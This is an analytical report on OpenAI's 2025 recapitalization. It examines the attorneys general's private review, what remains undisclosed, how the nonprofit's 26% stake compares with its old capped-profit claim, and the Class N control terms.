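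Basic questions were still unanswered when the recapitalization closed. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, Robert Bartlett, a professor of law and business at Stanford, said it was unclear how far the two boards would overlap and who would sit on the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI did not respond when the reporters asked how it would keep the nonprofit independent.

Jennings's announcement summarized her Statement of No Objection as eight commitments. The table lists the main documents behind the two decisions and shows whether each has since been made public.

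| Document | What the attorneys general disclosed | Public by November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's notices of 10 and 13 October | Their dates | No public copy known |
| The information OpenAI gave Bonta's office | The representations listed in the memorandum | Not as a whole; related evidence emerged in the Musk trial |
| Analysis by Moelis, Jennings's financial adviser | The firm's name | No public copy known |
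| The PBC's certificate of incorporation | Extracts in the memorandum | Yes; Delaware companies file these with the state |
| Board resolution of 15 September 2024 on the Safety and Security Committee's powers | One quoted clause | No public copy known |
| Contract giving that committee an approval right over the PBC's safety decisions | A summary, and a promise to send Bonta the contract | No public copy known |
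| Support and Services Agreement, under which the PBC gives the nonprofit staff and technology | A summary | No public copy known |

The two contracts may become public if OpenAI sells shares on the stock market, because a prospectus normally includes a company's important contracts. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft prospectus in June 2026. OpenAI later postponed the listing. Brockman has said he thinks the company will be ready in 2027, according to *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*, a Russian-language Sostav article based on Reuters. The charity's beneficiaries may therefore obtain documents through securities law that they did not get from the charity review.

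### How California reviews the sale of a nonprofit hospital

California requires a public process for some charity transactions. Under sections 5914 to 5919 of the Corporations Code, a nonprofit that wants to sell a hospital to a for-profit buyer needs the attorney general's written consent. The review has four main steps:

1. The nonprofit gives the attorney general written notice of the proposed sale and its terms.
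2. For larger hospitals, the attorney general obtains an independent health care impact statement, which examines how the sale would affect services such as emergency care and the treatment of poor patients.
3. The attorney general holds at least one public meeting in the hospital's county, after announcing it in a local newspaper at least 14 days ahead.
4. Within 90 days, or 135 with an extension, the attorney general consents, consents with conditions or refuses. The law lists the factors to consider, including whether the nonprofit is getting fair market value.

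Kamala Harris used an earlier version of this process as attorney general when the Daughters of Charity Health System, a Catholic nonprofit, agreed in 2014 to sell its six struggling hospitals to Prime Healthcare, a for-profit chain. Consultants studied the likely effects on each community, and Harris's office held public meetings where supporters and opponents of the buyer spoke. In February 2015 she approved the sale on conditions that included keeping most of the hospitals open for ten years. Prime considered the conditions too costly and withdrew in March. Harris approved a deal with an investment firm that December, but the hospital system filed for bankruptcy in 2018.

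People in the affected towns knew what Harris required and could argue about it before she decided. But the process did not save the hospital system. OpenAI's supporters could also point out that the first buyer withdrew, and that OpenAI's investors had a similar right to withdraw.

OpenAI did not run a health facility, so none of this applied to it, and it faced at most the notice requirement in section 5913. The Blue Cross conversion that EyesOnOpenAI cites as a precedent also involved a health care nonprofit.

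Bonta could probably have held a public meeting voluntarily, since nothing in the Supervision Act appears to forbid one. It would have been harder to organize than a hospital meeting, because a hospital's patients mostly live nearby and OpenAI's beneficiaries live everywhere. An impact statement would also have been harder to prepare. Consultants can count a hospital's beds and emergency visits, but for OpenAI they would have had to predict how directors would handle AI models that did not yet exist. The statement could still have described the powers the nonprofit was giving up and how its advisers had valued them.

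### OpenAI's own consultation

The closest thing to a public hearing was the advisory commission OpenAI appointed in April 2025. Daniel Zingale, who had advised three California governors, ran it. According to The Decoder, its members were Dolores Huerta, Robert Ross, former media executive Monica Lozano, and political and financial adviser Jack Oliver.

The Commission to Advise OpenAI’s Nonprofit (2025) reported on 16 July that it had heard from more than 500 people and 100 organizations in three months. A single public meeting would probably reach fewer. The commission said that it had initiated every meeting and that OpenAI had given it "unfettered access" to senior researchers. The San Francisco Foundation took part in a listening session despite its April petition.

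But OpenAI had asked the commission about philanthropy, and most of the commission's report concerns what the nonprofit should fund, such as community organizing, AI education and emergency grants. The report did not assess the price of the recapitalization. It also could not have influenced the decision to keep the nonprofit in control, which OpenAI had announced more than two months earlier. Participants complained to the commission that consultation "too often arrives after decisions are made".

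The commission did offer some advice on governance, calling for nonprofit directors who put the mission first, stronger conflict-of-interest rules, and regular public reports with evidence of progress. It also described OpenAI as the only major AI developer whose structure made it accountable to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and recommended that their oversight continue after the review. The California memorandum later required annual public reports, though there is no evidence that the idea came from the commission.

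OpenAI chose the commission's members and subject, and Newsday reported that the recommendations were not binding. OpenAI's board called the contributions "valuable input" but did not promise to adopt any of them. In a hospital review, by contrast, members of the public comment on the sale itself to an official who can reject it.

### The arguments over secrecy

Private talks gave the attorneys general more room to bargain. If Bonta had published the minimum he would accept, OpenAI would have had little reason to offer more. OpenAI could also make concessions without a public fight over each one. The Delaware Department of Justice quoted Jennings as calling the process "a long and intensive negotiation", and the nonprofit kept control.

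The critics can reasonably reply that this reason largely stopped applying when OpenAI signed. Publishing the analysis on 28 October could not have weakened Bonta's position in talks that were over. It might have weakened his position in later talks, because OpenAI has to notify him of certain future changes and would know how his office judges a deal. That risk could justify withholding some internal legal advice, but it is a weak reason to withhold everything about the price.

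OpenAI also had trade secrets to protect. Anyone valuing the nonprofit's claim on future profits would have wanted revenue forecasts and the caps negotiated with each investor, and competitors could have used that information. But merging companies routinely publish summaries of their bankers' analysis that give the methods and the range of values without releasing the underlying files. Jennings could have done the same with Moelis's work. She did not, so the beneficiaries have no way to check the valuation she relied on. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI was still asking Bonta for an independent valuation, according to the Economic Security Project.

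It is less clear whether secrecy made OpenAI more candid. A company may hand over sensitive documents more readily if it expects them to stay private. But Bonta could have compelled OpenAI to produce records, and his promise not to object held only if OpenAI had left out nothing important. Former employees and business partners are among the people most likely to notice an omission, but they could not see what OpenAI had told him.

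A dispute in May 2026 illustrates the problem. As the chip company Cerebras Systems prepared to sell shares to the public, a filing disclosed its ties to senior people at OpenAI, which had agreed to buy computing equipment from it. Cerebras's website listed Altman, Brockman and Adam D'Angelo, an OpenAI director, among its investors. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that EyesOnOpenAI called this evidence of self-dealing and asked Bonta to investigate whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office. OpenAI may have told Bonta about these investments during the review, but the coalition could not know because the information OpenAI gave him is private.

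In his November 2026 lawsuit, Bonta accused OpenAI of a "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" about the safety of its models, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI says it has been open about the Hugging Face attack. The accusation weakens the case for trusting private assurances, though it does not show that OpenAI misled him in 2025.

Speed was another argument for private talks, since OpenAI could lose billions of dollars if it missed its investors' deadline at the end of 2025. A hospital-style review might not have made it miss that deadline. OpenAI closed the deal 176 days after announcing its revised plan on 5 May, and a hospital review takes at most 135 days under the ordinary deadlines. OpenAI could fairly reply that the review period starts only when the attorney general has complete terms, which OpenAI did not have in May. It was still negotiating with Microsoft in September.

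Critics also wanted written reasons for the decision. The memorandum records what OpenAI told Bonta and what each side agreed to. It lists the fairness of the exchange as something he relied on but doesn't explain why he thought it was fair. His office had explained more to Musk when it refused to let him sue in the state's name. When Musk asked the office to reconsider, a supervising deputy attorney general replied that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration", according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025). So written reasons would have let people find mistakes, but would not necessarily have given outsiders a way to appeal.

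There is a serious argument for Bonta's decision not to give reasons. If he had published a finding that the exchange was fair, OpenAI could have quoted it against him in any later lawsuit. By withholding his reasons and reserving all his rights, he kept more freedom to act if new facts emerged.

Because the terms were negotiated privately, other charities learn little from the case. Under paragraph 23, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's memorandum applies only to the parties. Lawyers for another AI charity can read the terms OpenAI accepted, but they cannot tell which ones Bonta thought the law required and which he obtained by bargaining. He could have explained the legal test he applied without ruling on whether OpenAI had met it.

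### Requests for public records

EyesOnOpenAI also requested records under California's public-records law. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, coalition members Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026) wrote on 22 July that Bonta's office had responded by confirming "an ongoing investigation into OpenAI".

This was news because many people had assumed the review ended with the non-objection. It is unclear what the office was investigating, but it was probably not the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had disclosed only the day before the article appeared. Bonta announced a formal investigation of that attack in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

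The office may have kept its charity investigation open after October 2025, or it may have been looking at ChatGPT's safety. In February 2026 California officials told OpenAI that they were still monitoring how it kept its products safe, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian report on a Reuters interview with Bonta. The office may also have given the reply mainly to withhold documents, since California's records law exempts many investigative files. The reply does not show that Bonta had reopened the agreement, which the coalition had asked him to do in May.

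Most people have even less access in Delaware, where only the state's own citizens have a right to public records. Three days after Jennings announced her decision, her chief deputy concluded in a case unrelated to OpenAI that a state agency could refuse a request because the person asking was not a Delaware citizen, and noted that the US Supreme Court had upheld a similar law (Logan, 2025). Jennings represents all of humanity as the beneficiaries of OpenAI's charity, but almost none of them have a legal right to request her records.

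## What the nonprofit received for its assets

The nonprofit received its 26% stake, the warrant and free use of the PBC's research and services in exchange for its claim on profits above the investors' caps. Outsiders don't have the attorneys general's financial analysis, so they have to judge the exchange from press reports, OpenAI's statements and arithmetic. Their conclusion depends mostly on how much investors could have collected before reaching their caps.

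### The old claim on profits

In 2019, the nonprofit exchanged its assets for a stake that was capped like an investor's, as OpenAI told Bonta in May 2025. The nonprofit also held the residual stake, the right to everything above the caps.

That right could have become enormously valuable, but the nonprofit would be paid last. Fortune (2024) reported that under Microsoft's 2023 deal, 75% of OpenAI's profits would go to Microsoft until it had recovered its $13 billion investment.

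The caps may have been set to rise by 20% a year from 2025, according to 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist cited in the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. OpenAI had not acknowledged the increase. At that rate, a cap would reach about 2.5 times its original level in five years and 6.2 times in ten. If OpenAI's value grew more slowly than the caps, the nonprofit might never have received anything from its residual stake.

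The nonprofit had little money. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, and in 2024 it received $4,433 in contributions and made $7.6 million in grants, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). It relied on its control of the business for most of its charitable work. In its 2024 tax return, the OpenAI Foundation listed the business's achievements among its own because it controlled the companies responsible.

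### Stock, a warrant and free services

The nonprofit's new stock gains or loses value with the whole company, whether or not investors have made a large profit. Taylor wrote that the stock gives the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The nonprofit can in principle sell some of its shares to fund grants, while the residual stake would have paid out only after everyone else had been paid.

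OpenAI describes the warrant as a right to buy shares at a set price. It requires the share price to rise tenfold by October 2040, which means growth of about 16.6% a year and would make the shares that existed at closing worth about $5 trillion. The further the share price is above the set price on that date, the more stock the nonprofit gets.

This description fits a common kind of warrant whose holder takes the profit in shares instead of paying cash to buy them. For example, if a warrant covers 1 million shares at $100 each and the price reaches $200, the holder receives the $100 million gain as 500,000 shares. Without knowing how many shares the nonprofit's warrant covers, outsiders cannot calculate its value.

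Like the old residual stake, the warrant pays only if the company's value passes a threshold, but that threshold is probably far higher than the caps were. Until the share price has risen tenfold, the nonprofit gains from any growth only in proportion to the shares it owns.

Paragraph 13 of the California Attorney General's memorandum requires the PBC to give the nonprofit, "without compensation", the staff, AI models, research and other support it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides. The PBC cannot end the arrangement without the nonprofit's written consent. Unlike the paragraphs on control, paragraph 13 applies whether or not the nonprofit keeps its Class N stock.

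Free access could be very useful to a charity that wants to use AI for medical research, because it would otherwise have to pay for computing and compete with companies for scientists. But any access to advanced research must preserve the value of OpenAI's intellectual property, and this condition would probably prevent the nonprofit from releasing a leading model to the public. Most of the directors who would request the services also sit on the board of the company that would provide them.

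Paragraph 13 gives free access only to the nonprofit, whereas Weissman had asked for much wider access in 2024. In Public Citizen's *Fourth Letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta*, he proposed that independent experts decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI. After that, OpenAI would at minimum have to license the technology free of charge to California and the US government, which could pass it on to users able to guarantee its safe use.

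### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative because the later caps are secret. Let V be the company's value and C the most that everyone except the nonprofit could collect under the caps. If V is greater than C, the nonprofit's old claim is worth V − C. Its new stake is worth 0.26V. The old claim is worth more when V − C > 0.26V, which simplifies to V > C/0.74.

The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine estimated C at about $272 billion. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites this figure in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, but thinks it was too low. He also notes that OpenAI has raised more money since. The table therefore also includes a C of $600 billion, a round number that allows for later investors.

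| Value of the company (V) | Old claim if C is $272 billion | Old claim if C is $600 billion | New 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $28 billion | Nothing | $78 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $852 billion | $580 billion | $252 billion | $222 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $978 billion | $650 billion | $325 billion |

If Levine's figure for C is right, the nonprofit does better under the old terms once the company is worth more than $368 billion. At the $500 billion valuation of October 2025, it would have lost $98 billion in the exchange. If C is $600 billion, the old terms are better only once the company is worth more than $811 billion.

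At a valuation of $500 billion, the nonprofit neither gained nor lost from the exchange if C was $370 billion. Levine's estimate of C is well below that, but later funding could easily have made up the difference. If the $40 billion round led by SoftBank had capped returns at three times the investment, it would have added $120 billion and raised C to $392 billion, and the nonprofit would have gained slightly. Without knowing the actual caps, outsiders cannot tell whether the nonprofit gained or lost.

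The formula also uses a single known value for the company, which understates what the old claim was worth. Suppose OpenAI had an even chance of being worth $100 billion or $900 billion, for an average of $500 billion. With C at $272 billion, the old claim would pay nothing in the bad case and $628 billion in the good one, an average of $314 billion. The new stake would still average $130 billion. The old terms suited a charity that expected its company either to fail or to become one of the most valuable in history. OpenAI's founders had talked about the company that way. Brockman once said that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value it created would go back to the world.

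The new stock has a timing advantage because the nonprofit can sell it much sooner, whereas it might have waited 20 years for its residual profits. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $100 that arrives in 20 years is worth about $15 today.

Dilution, the shrinking of existing owners' shares when a company brings in new investors, probably also hurts the nonprofit less with the new stock than it would have under the old terms. Under those terms, every new investor would have added a capped claim ahead of the nonprofit's. If OpenAI had raised $122 billion with returns capped at five times the investment, C would have grown by $610 billion. Issuing ordinary stock also reduces the nonprofit's percentage, but it gives no one a claim ahead of the nonprofit's.

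The formula leaves out the warrant, which adds an unknown amount to the value of what the nonprofit received. It also leaves out control, which the nonprofit kept through its Class N stock, though on weaker terms than before.

### Estimates of what control was worth

Weissman's estimate of at least $30 billion was for control alone. He made it in the fall of 2024, when the business was reportedly worth $150 billion and seemed likely to leave the nonprofit's control. He wrote that buyers normally pay 20% to 30% of a company's value for the power to run it, and 20% of $150 billion is $30 billion. He thought the figure should be higher because the new owners could switch the business from serving the public to pursuing profit. He also wanted separate compensation for the loss of the profit caps.

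By October 2025 the same method would have given $100 billion to $150 billion. But the nonprofit was no longer selling control, so OpenAI had a good reason not to pay the full premium. It had a weaker reason to pay no premium, because the PBC's directors can now weigh profit against the mission in most decisions. No public document shows whether the nonprofit's advisers put a price on that change.

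In February 2025, Musk's group offered $97.4 billion in cash for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of the business. The group based its price on OpenAI's past results and the projections it could get. When the recapitalization closed, the nonprofit held stock worth more than that and still had control. But the bid looks much better than the final deal as a share of the company's value, because $97.4 billion was about 65% of the $150 billion valuation from the previous fall. This comparison probably overstates the bid's advantage, since OpenAI may have been worth considerably more by February.

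A competitor's offer is also weak evidence of a fair price. If Musk wanted to buy OpenAI, he had a reason to bid below its full value. If he mainly wanted to disrupt the restructuring, as OpenAI claimed, he had a reason to name a high figure he never expected to pay.

### Estimates of the loss from the caps

Critics think the nonprofit lost far more by giving up its residual stake. Mowshowitz put the loss at more than $250 billion and saw a plausible case for more than $500 billion, though he left the full calculation to others. He had also argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Levine's estimate of C gives a similar result, about 46%.

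The $250 billion estimate is harder to support at the October 2025 valuation. To lose that much and still hold $130 billion, the nonprofit would have needed to start with $380 billion, or 76% of the company. It could not have lost $500 billion, because the whole company was worth only that much. Mowshowitz at first thought the valuation excluded the nonprofit's share, but later corrected himself.

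His estimates make more sense if OpenAI becomes much more valuable. When he wrote, the company was reportedly considering a stock market listing at $1 trillion. At that value, with C at $272 billion, the nonprofit's loss would be $468 billion. He also thought that most of the money OpenAI might make would come from scenarios where its profits exceed $1 trillion. The Midas Project gave a wider range, "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars", which is reasonable given how little anyone outside OpenAI knows about the caps.

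The journalist Garrison Lovely used the economist Anton Korinek's models of the value of AGI to calculate a value of $30.9 trillion for the company, nearly all of which would have gone to the nonprofit under the old terms. Mowshowitz rejected this figure as a basis for valuing the deal, partly because extra profits matter less once profits are that large.

Mowshowitz criticized the price but was fairly satisfied with the nonprofit's control rights. He thought that if those rights lasted and the nonprofit used them well, they would matter more than its share of the profits. But he thought a charity with a smaller financial stake would find it harder to keep control.

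### OpenAI's case for ordinary stock

OpenAI's best argument is that a smaller share of a company that can raise money is worth more than a larger claim on one that cannot. According to The Daily Upside, $30 billion of SoftBank investment depended on the change, more than earlier reports had said. Nolan (2025), in Fortune, described ordinary stock as critical to raising the billions OpenAI needed for models and data centers.

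By Levine's estimate, the nonprofit's old claim was worth $228 billion when OpenAI was worth $500 billion. A 26% stake is worth the same amount if OpenAI is worth $877 billion. If OpenAI would not have grown under the old terms, the nonprofit would break even if exchanging its claim for ordinary stock helped the company reach that value. But OpenAI would probably have grown somewhat anyway, making the old claim worth more, so the company would have to be worth more than $877 billion for the nonprofit to break even.

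Mowshowitz accepts that new investors might have insisted on uncapped stock, but he sees no reason to free earlier investors from their caps. He also doubts that investors who bought in when OpenAI was worth less than $200 billion would have demanded their money back when it was worth $500 billion. OpenAI could answer that it had promised to simplify its ownership, and that a mix of capped and uncapped claims would have complicated it.

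But OpenAI could have given everyone ordinary stock and still made the earlier investors pay for the removal of their caps, by giving them fewer shares and the nonprofit more. Microsoft's share did fall, from 32.5% to 27%, although new investors may account for the drop. The need for ordinary stock explains why OpenAI had to remove the caps, but not why the nonprofit should hold 26% instead of 40% or 50%.

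### Moelis and the finding of fairness

In May 2025, Delaware Attorney General Jennings planned to hire an investment bank to help with an independent valuation of OpenAI's assets, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Delaware AG Seeking Bank to Advise on OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). She chose Moelis, which the Delaware Department of Justice described as an independent adviser retained to "fully analyze the proposed transaction". Moelis analysts also supported Owen Lefkon, the state's director of fraud and consumer protection, in the talks with OpenAI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

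Jennings could therefore challenge OpenAI's figures and bargain over them. Moelis's conclusions remain private. She had wanted fair financial treatment for the nonprofit, but none of the eight commitments she listed concerns the size of its stake.

In paragraph 22 of California's memorandum, OpenAI represented that the exchange was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, and Bonta agreed not to object in reliance on this and other representations. The memorandum does not record that Bonta reached this conclusion himself. It mentions his advisers but does not name them or describe any valuation by them.

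The wording resembles that of a fairness opinion, a letter in which an investment bank tells a company's board that a price is fair. Banks usually base these opinions on management's forecasts and decide whether the price falls within a reasonable range. They do not claim that it was the best price available or that the two sides negotiated properly. Bonta's wording is even looser, because a "reasonable" exchange could satisfy it.

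The range can be wide. In the worked example, a competent and honest adviser could have put C between $350 billion and $400 billion, valued the old claim at $100 billion to $150 billion, and called the $130 billion stake fair. Another competent and honest adviser could have used Levine's estimate and found that conclusion much harder to justify.

OpenAI says that the nonprofit's board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. This is some evidence of a careful process. But every director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, was also going to serve on the PBC's board, and that overlap could have led a judge to apply Delaware's entire fairness test.

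A price can be fair when the parties agree on it and look low a year later, so OpenAI's later growth does not by itself make the representation false. Bonta would have a stronger case if OpenAI had forecasts in October 2025 that pointed to a much higher value and did not give them to his office.

### The stake in 2026

OpenAI's value rose quickly after the exchange. In late March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC*. If the new investors received stock in proportion, they got about 14% of the company. Unless the nonprofit also received new shares, its stake would have fallen from 26% to about 22% but risen in value from $130 billion to about $190 billion. In May, Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public* still gave the stake as roughly 26%, but that may be the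 figure from closing.

In early November 2026, OpenAI raised about $11 billion more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. It had earlier hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. At the $1.25 trillion valuation, a 22% stake would be worth about $275 billion and a 26% stake about $325 billion. Both figures are paper values based on what a few investors paid for a small part of the company.

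The $122 billion round supports OpenAI's claim that ordinary stock would help it raise money. It is weaker evidence of whether the nonprofit received enough, because a 40% stake would have risen in value just as fast.

Neither the California memorandum nor Jennings's published list of commitments sets a minimum for the nonprofit's financial stake. The memorandum requires OpenAI to notify Bonta before certain changes to control, but not before it issues ordinary stock that reduces the nonprofit's percentage. This dilution would not affect the nonprofit's right to appoint directors, which comes from the Class N stock.

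In March 2026 the nonprofit pledged to grant $1 billion over the following year, WTOP News reported, after promising $25 billion in October 2025 without a timetable. The $1 billion is more than 130 times what it granted in 2024, but less than 1% of what its stake was worth when the recapitalization closed.

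## The agreed terms on nonprofit control

The nonprofit's power over the PBC comes from its Class N stock and from promises OpenAI made to the two attorneys general, regardless of how much of the company the nonprofit owns. The attorneys general recorded those promises in separate documents a day apart. These terms protect the nonprofit well against outside investors but much less against its own directors, who may give up the Class N stock and nearly all of whom also sit on the PBC's board.

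### The two documents

The California Attorney General's memorandum is a six-page agreement between Bonta and the nonprofit. Elizabeth Kim, a senior assistant attorney general, signed for the state. Renny Hwang signed for the nonprofit, although the signature block lists him as deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, LLC, a separate OpenAI company.

Delaware's document is a Statement of No Objection from Jennings, which includes the commitments she relied on. Early coverage drew mostly on her press release, but the Statement is also public. Delaware posted it on the state's news site, and Not For Private Gain cites it paragraph by paragraph. The eight points in the press release omit parts of the Statement, such as the promise about teenagers in paragraph 10.

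In a review of OpenAI's compliance, Not For Private Gain (2026) matched the paragraphs of the two documents. The table follows that matching.

| | Delaware's Statement of No Objection | California memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 28 October 2025 | 27 October 2025 |
| Form | Statement issued by Jennings | Agreement between Bonta and the nonprofit |
| Power to appoint and remove PBC directors | Paragraph 1 | Paragraph 2 |
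| Same mission for both bodies; OpenAI Charter | 2–3 | 3–4 |
| Duties of the nonprofit's directors | 4 | 5 |
| Actions that need the nonprofit's consent | 5 | 7 |
| Safety duty and Safety and Security Committee | 6–9 | 8–11 |
| Teenagers | 10 | 12 |
| Free services for the nonprofit | 11 | 13 |
| Nonprofit-only directors, independence, board committees | 12–14 | 14–16 |
| Public reports and meetings with the attorney general | 15–16 | 17–18 |
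| Notice of major changes; outside experts | 17–18 | 19–20 |
| Training for directors on both boards | 19 | 21 |
| Headquarters in California, and notice of a move | None | 1 and 19(d) |
| Charitable assets in California | None | 6 |

All the terms on control of the PBC appear in both documents. The terms that only California added concern its own jurisdiction and economy. The overlap helps the public because either attorney general could complain about a breach without waiting for the other.

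### Appointing and removing directors

Paragraph 2 of the memorandum gives the nonprofit's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint the PBC's directors, but only "the power and authority" to remove them. The Delaware Department of Justice made the same distinction in its press release. Transformer missed it and reported that the nonprofit alone could remove directors. *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, published in the journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete, made the same mistake, even though the newsletter had obtained and published the PBC's certificate of incorporation.

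Not For Private Gain pointed out that Article V of that certificate also lets stockholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote. Stockholders other than the nonprofit may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The PBC had eight directors when the recapitalization closed, so those stockholders could have removed two in a year.

Such a vote would have been hard to win. If every share carried one vote and the nonprofit voted its 26% against removal, about nine-tenths of the other 74% would have had to support it. It could not have passed without Microsoft, because employees and the remaining investors together held only 47%. Even if it had passed, the nonprofit's board would have chosen the replacements.

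Investors cannot use their power to remove directors to take over the board. They could use it to punish a director who put the mission ahead of returns, and a director who expects that may act more cautiously. Not For Private Gain concluded that the limits on this power prevent gross abuse, but that giving stockholders any removal power weakens the nonprofit's control.

The nonprofit also lost the direct power to dismiss the chief executive, which its board had used against Altman in November 2023. The PBC's October 2025 bylaws require the votes of two-thirds of its nonemployee directors, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. That account comes from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Musk, as reported in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026).

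The change looks smaller when measured in votes. A majority of the nine-member nonprofit board of October 2025 was five. Seven of the PBC's eight directors were not employees, and two-thirds of seven, rounded up, is also five. But Kolter, who sits only on the nonprofit's board, no longer has a vote on removing the chief executive. Three directors can now block the removal, whereas before it would have taken four besides Altman himself.

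If the PBC's board refused to act, the nonprofit could replace enough directors to change the board's decision. Mowshowitz wanted the nonprofit to be able to appoint and fire the chief executive directly. He argued that the extra step of going through the board would matter most in a fast-moving crisis.

### Six decisions that need the nonprofit's consent

Under paragraph 7, the PBC needs the nonprofit's prior written approval to do any of the following:

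- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- amend Article III of its certificate, which states the mission;
- sell material assets or agree to a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that investment contracts generally use for a merger or sale that hands a company to new owners;
- issue more Class N stock;
- issue or create stock that can vote on the election of directors, with exceptions for some Class B stock;
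- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that would "disproportionately and adversely" affect the Class N holder.

These rights stop the PBC from bypassing the nonprofit's appointment power by issuing Class N stock to a friendly investor or letting ordinary stockholders vote on directors.

The wording is still open to argument in two places. One is the exception for Class B stock, which covers shares issued in acquisitions and the authorization of more Class B shares. Mowshowitz read the clause to mean that Class B stock cannot vote. But the exception would be unnecessary if that stock could never vote on directors, and the memorandum does not explain what votes it carries. The nonprofit's sole power to appoint directors should prevail, because both attorneys general made it a condition.

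The word "disproportionately" is also open to dispute. Suppose the PBC wanted to let a simple majority of stockholders, instead of two-thirds, remove a director. The nonprofit would say that this hurts it in particular as the Class N holder, because it appointed the directors at risk. The PBC could reply that the change treats every stockholder alike. The nonprofit has the better argument, but it might have to go to court to make it.

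Most business decisions are outside the list, and the PBC can make them without asking the nonprofit unless they fall under the separate rules on safety. By contrast, Not For Private Gain describes the nonprofit's power under the 2019 structure as "management-level" control, meaning that its board was in charge of the business itself, not only of choosing its leaders.

The nonprofit also lost its right to govern AGI, which OpenAI had once treated as central. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to commercialize it. Under the terms Microsoft agreed to in October 2025, its rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. Neither attorney general obtained a special right for the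 nonprofit to govern AGI. Not For Private Gain called this a "poignant loss", though it conceded that such a right would have been hard to reconcile with a stock market listing.

### How control survives a sale or a public offering

The nonprofit has its control rights through Class N stock and its share of the company's value through ordinary stock. Fortune (2026) confused the two when it reported that the nonprofit had "ceded 74% control" and kept only 26%. The nonprofit gave up any claim to 74% of the stock but still appoints every director.

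The nonprofit could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the PBC's board. Suppose the PBC has 1,000 ordinary shares, and the nonprofit owns 260 of them as well as the Class N stock. The PBC lists on a stock exchange and issues 200 new shares, and the nonprofit sells its 260 to pay for medical research. New investors would then own 460 of the 1,200 shares and get a share of the profits. The nonprofit would still appoint the whole board, and the PBC would still need its consent for the six actions.

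Bracy and Aguilar, the EyesOnOpenAI members, see this as a risk for investors, because a body legally bound to put its mission ahead of the share price could control the company with no money at stake. Their coalition asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal stock market regulator, to make OpenAI disclose such risks before any listing. But a sale might also help the nonprofit judge the PBC more impartially, because it would have less to gain from a rising share price. Not For Private Gain worried that the warrant, which pays only if the share price rises tenfold, gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed to caution.

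But selling the ordinary stock would make it easier for other shareholders to remove the nonprofit's directors. While the nonprofit holds 26%, removal takes about 90% of everyone else's votes. If it held none, two-thirds of the votes would be enough, and the other investors could reach that without Microsoft, assuming Microsoft kept its 27%. They could still remove no more than a third of the board in twelve months.

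The nonprofit can also choose to give up control. Paragraphs 2 and 7 apply only while it holds Class N stock, and under paragraph 2 the nonprofit's board decides whether to give up that stock. Mowshowitz asked what would happen if Altman wanted the board to give it up.

The memorandum requires 21 days' notice, but not Bonta's permission, before the nonprofit consents to a change of control of the PBC or to a charter amendment that reduces the Class N rights. Paragraph 19 does not mention surrendering the stock, but doing so would almost certainly change control of the PBC, so the notice rule should apply. Bonta or Jennings could then argue in court, under the Kirby decision, that giving up control threatens the charity's purpose. The nonprofit's directors would have to explain how giving up control served the mission better than keeping it.

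OpenAI can reasonably defend this flexibility, because a board that could never part with the stock would have to keep it even if another charity or a future public body were better placed to oversee the company. The memorandum could have allowed for that case by permitting a transfer only to another charity with the same mission. Under the current terms, the nonprofit's board could give up the stock without transferring it to anyone, which would benefit the PBC's other stockholders most.

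A public offering would test these terms, since new investors may ask for ordinary voting rights. The PBC could give them a vote on directors, but only if the nonprofit's board approved. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers would survive a listing, and asked the nonprofit to publish any approvals it gave in the process.

### Independent directors and overlapping boards

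When the recapitalization closed, the nonprofit had nine directors, and all except Kolter made up the PBC's board. Paragraph 14 required that within a year, by 28 October 2026, at least one "current NFP director" besides the chair of the Safety and Security Committee serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally, this required a director already in office to leave the PBC's board, so recruiting an outsider would not be enough. In Jennings's summary, the term requires only that any two nonprofit directors stay off the PBC's board. The two directors OpenAI added in July 2026 joined both boards, so their appointments satisfied neither version.

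Paragraph 15 requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent. Employees and managers do not qualify, nor does anyone with a relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The PBC's own board decides whether someone has such a relationship or interest.

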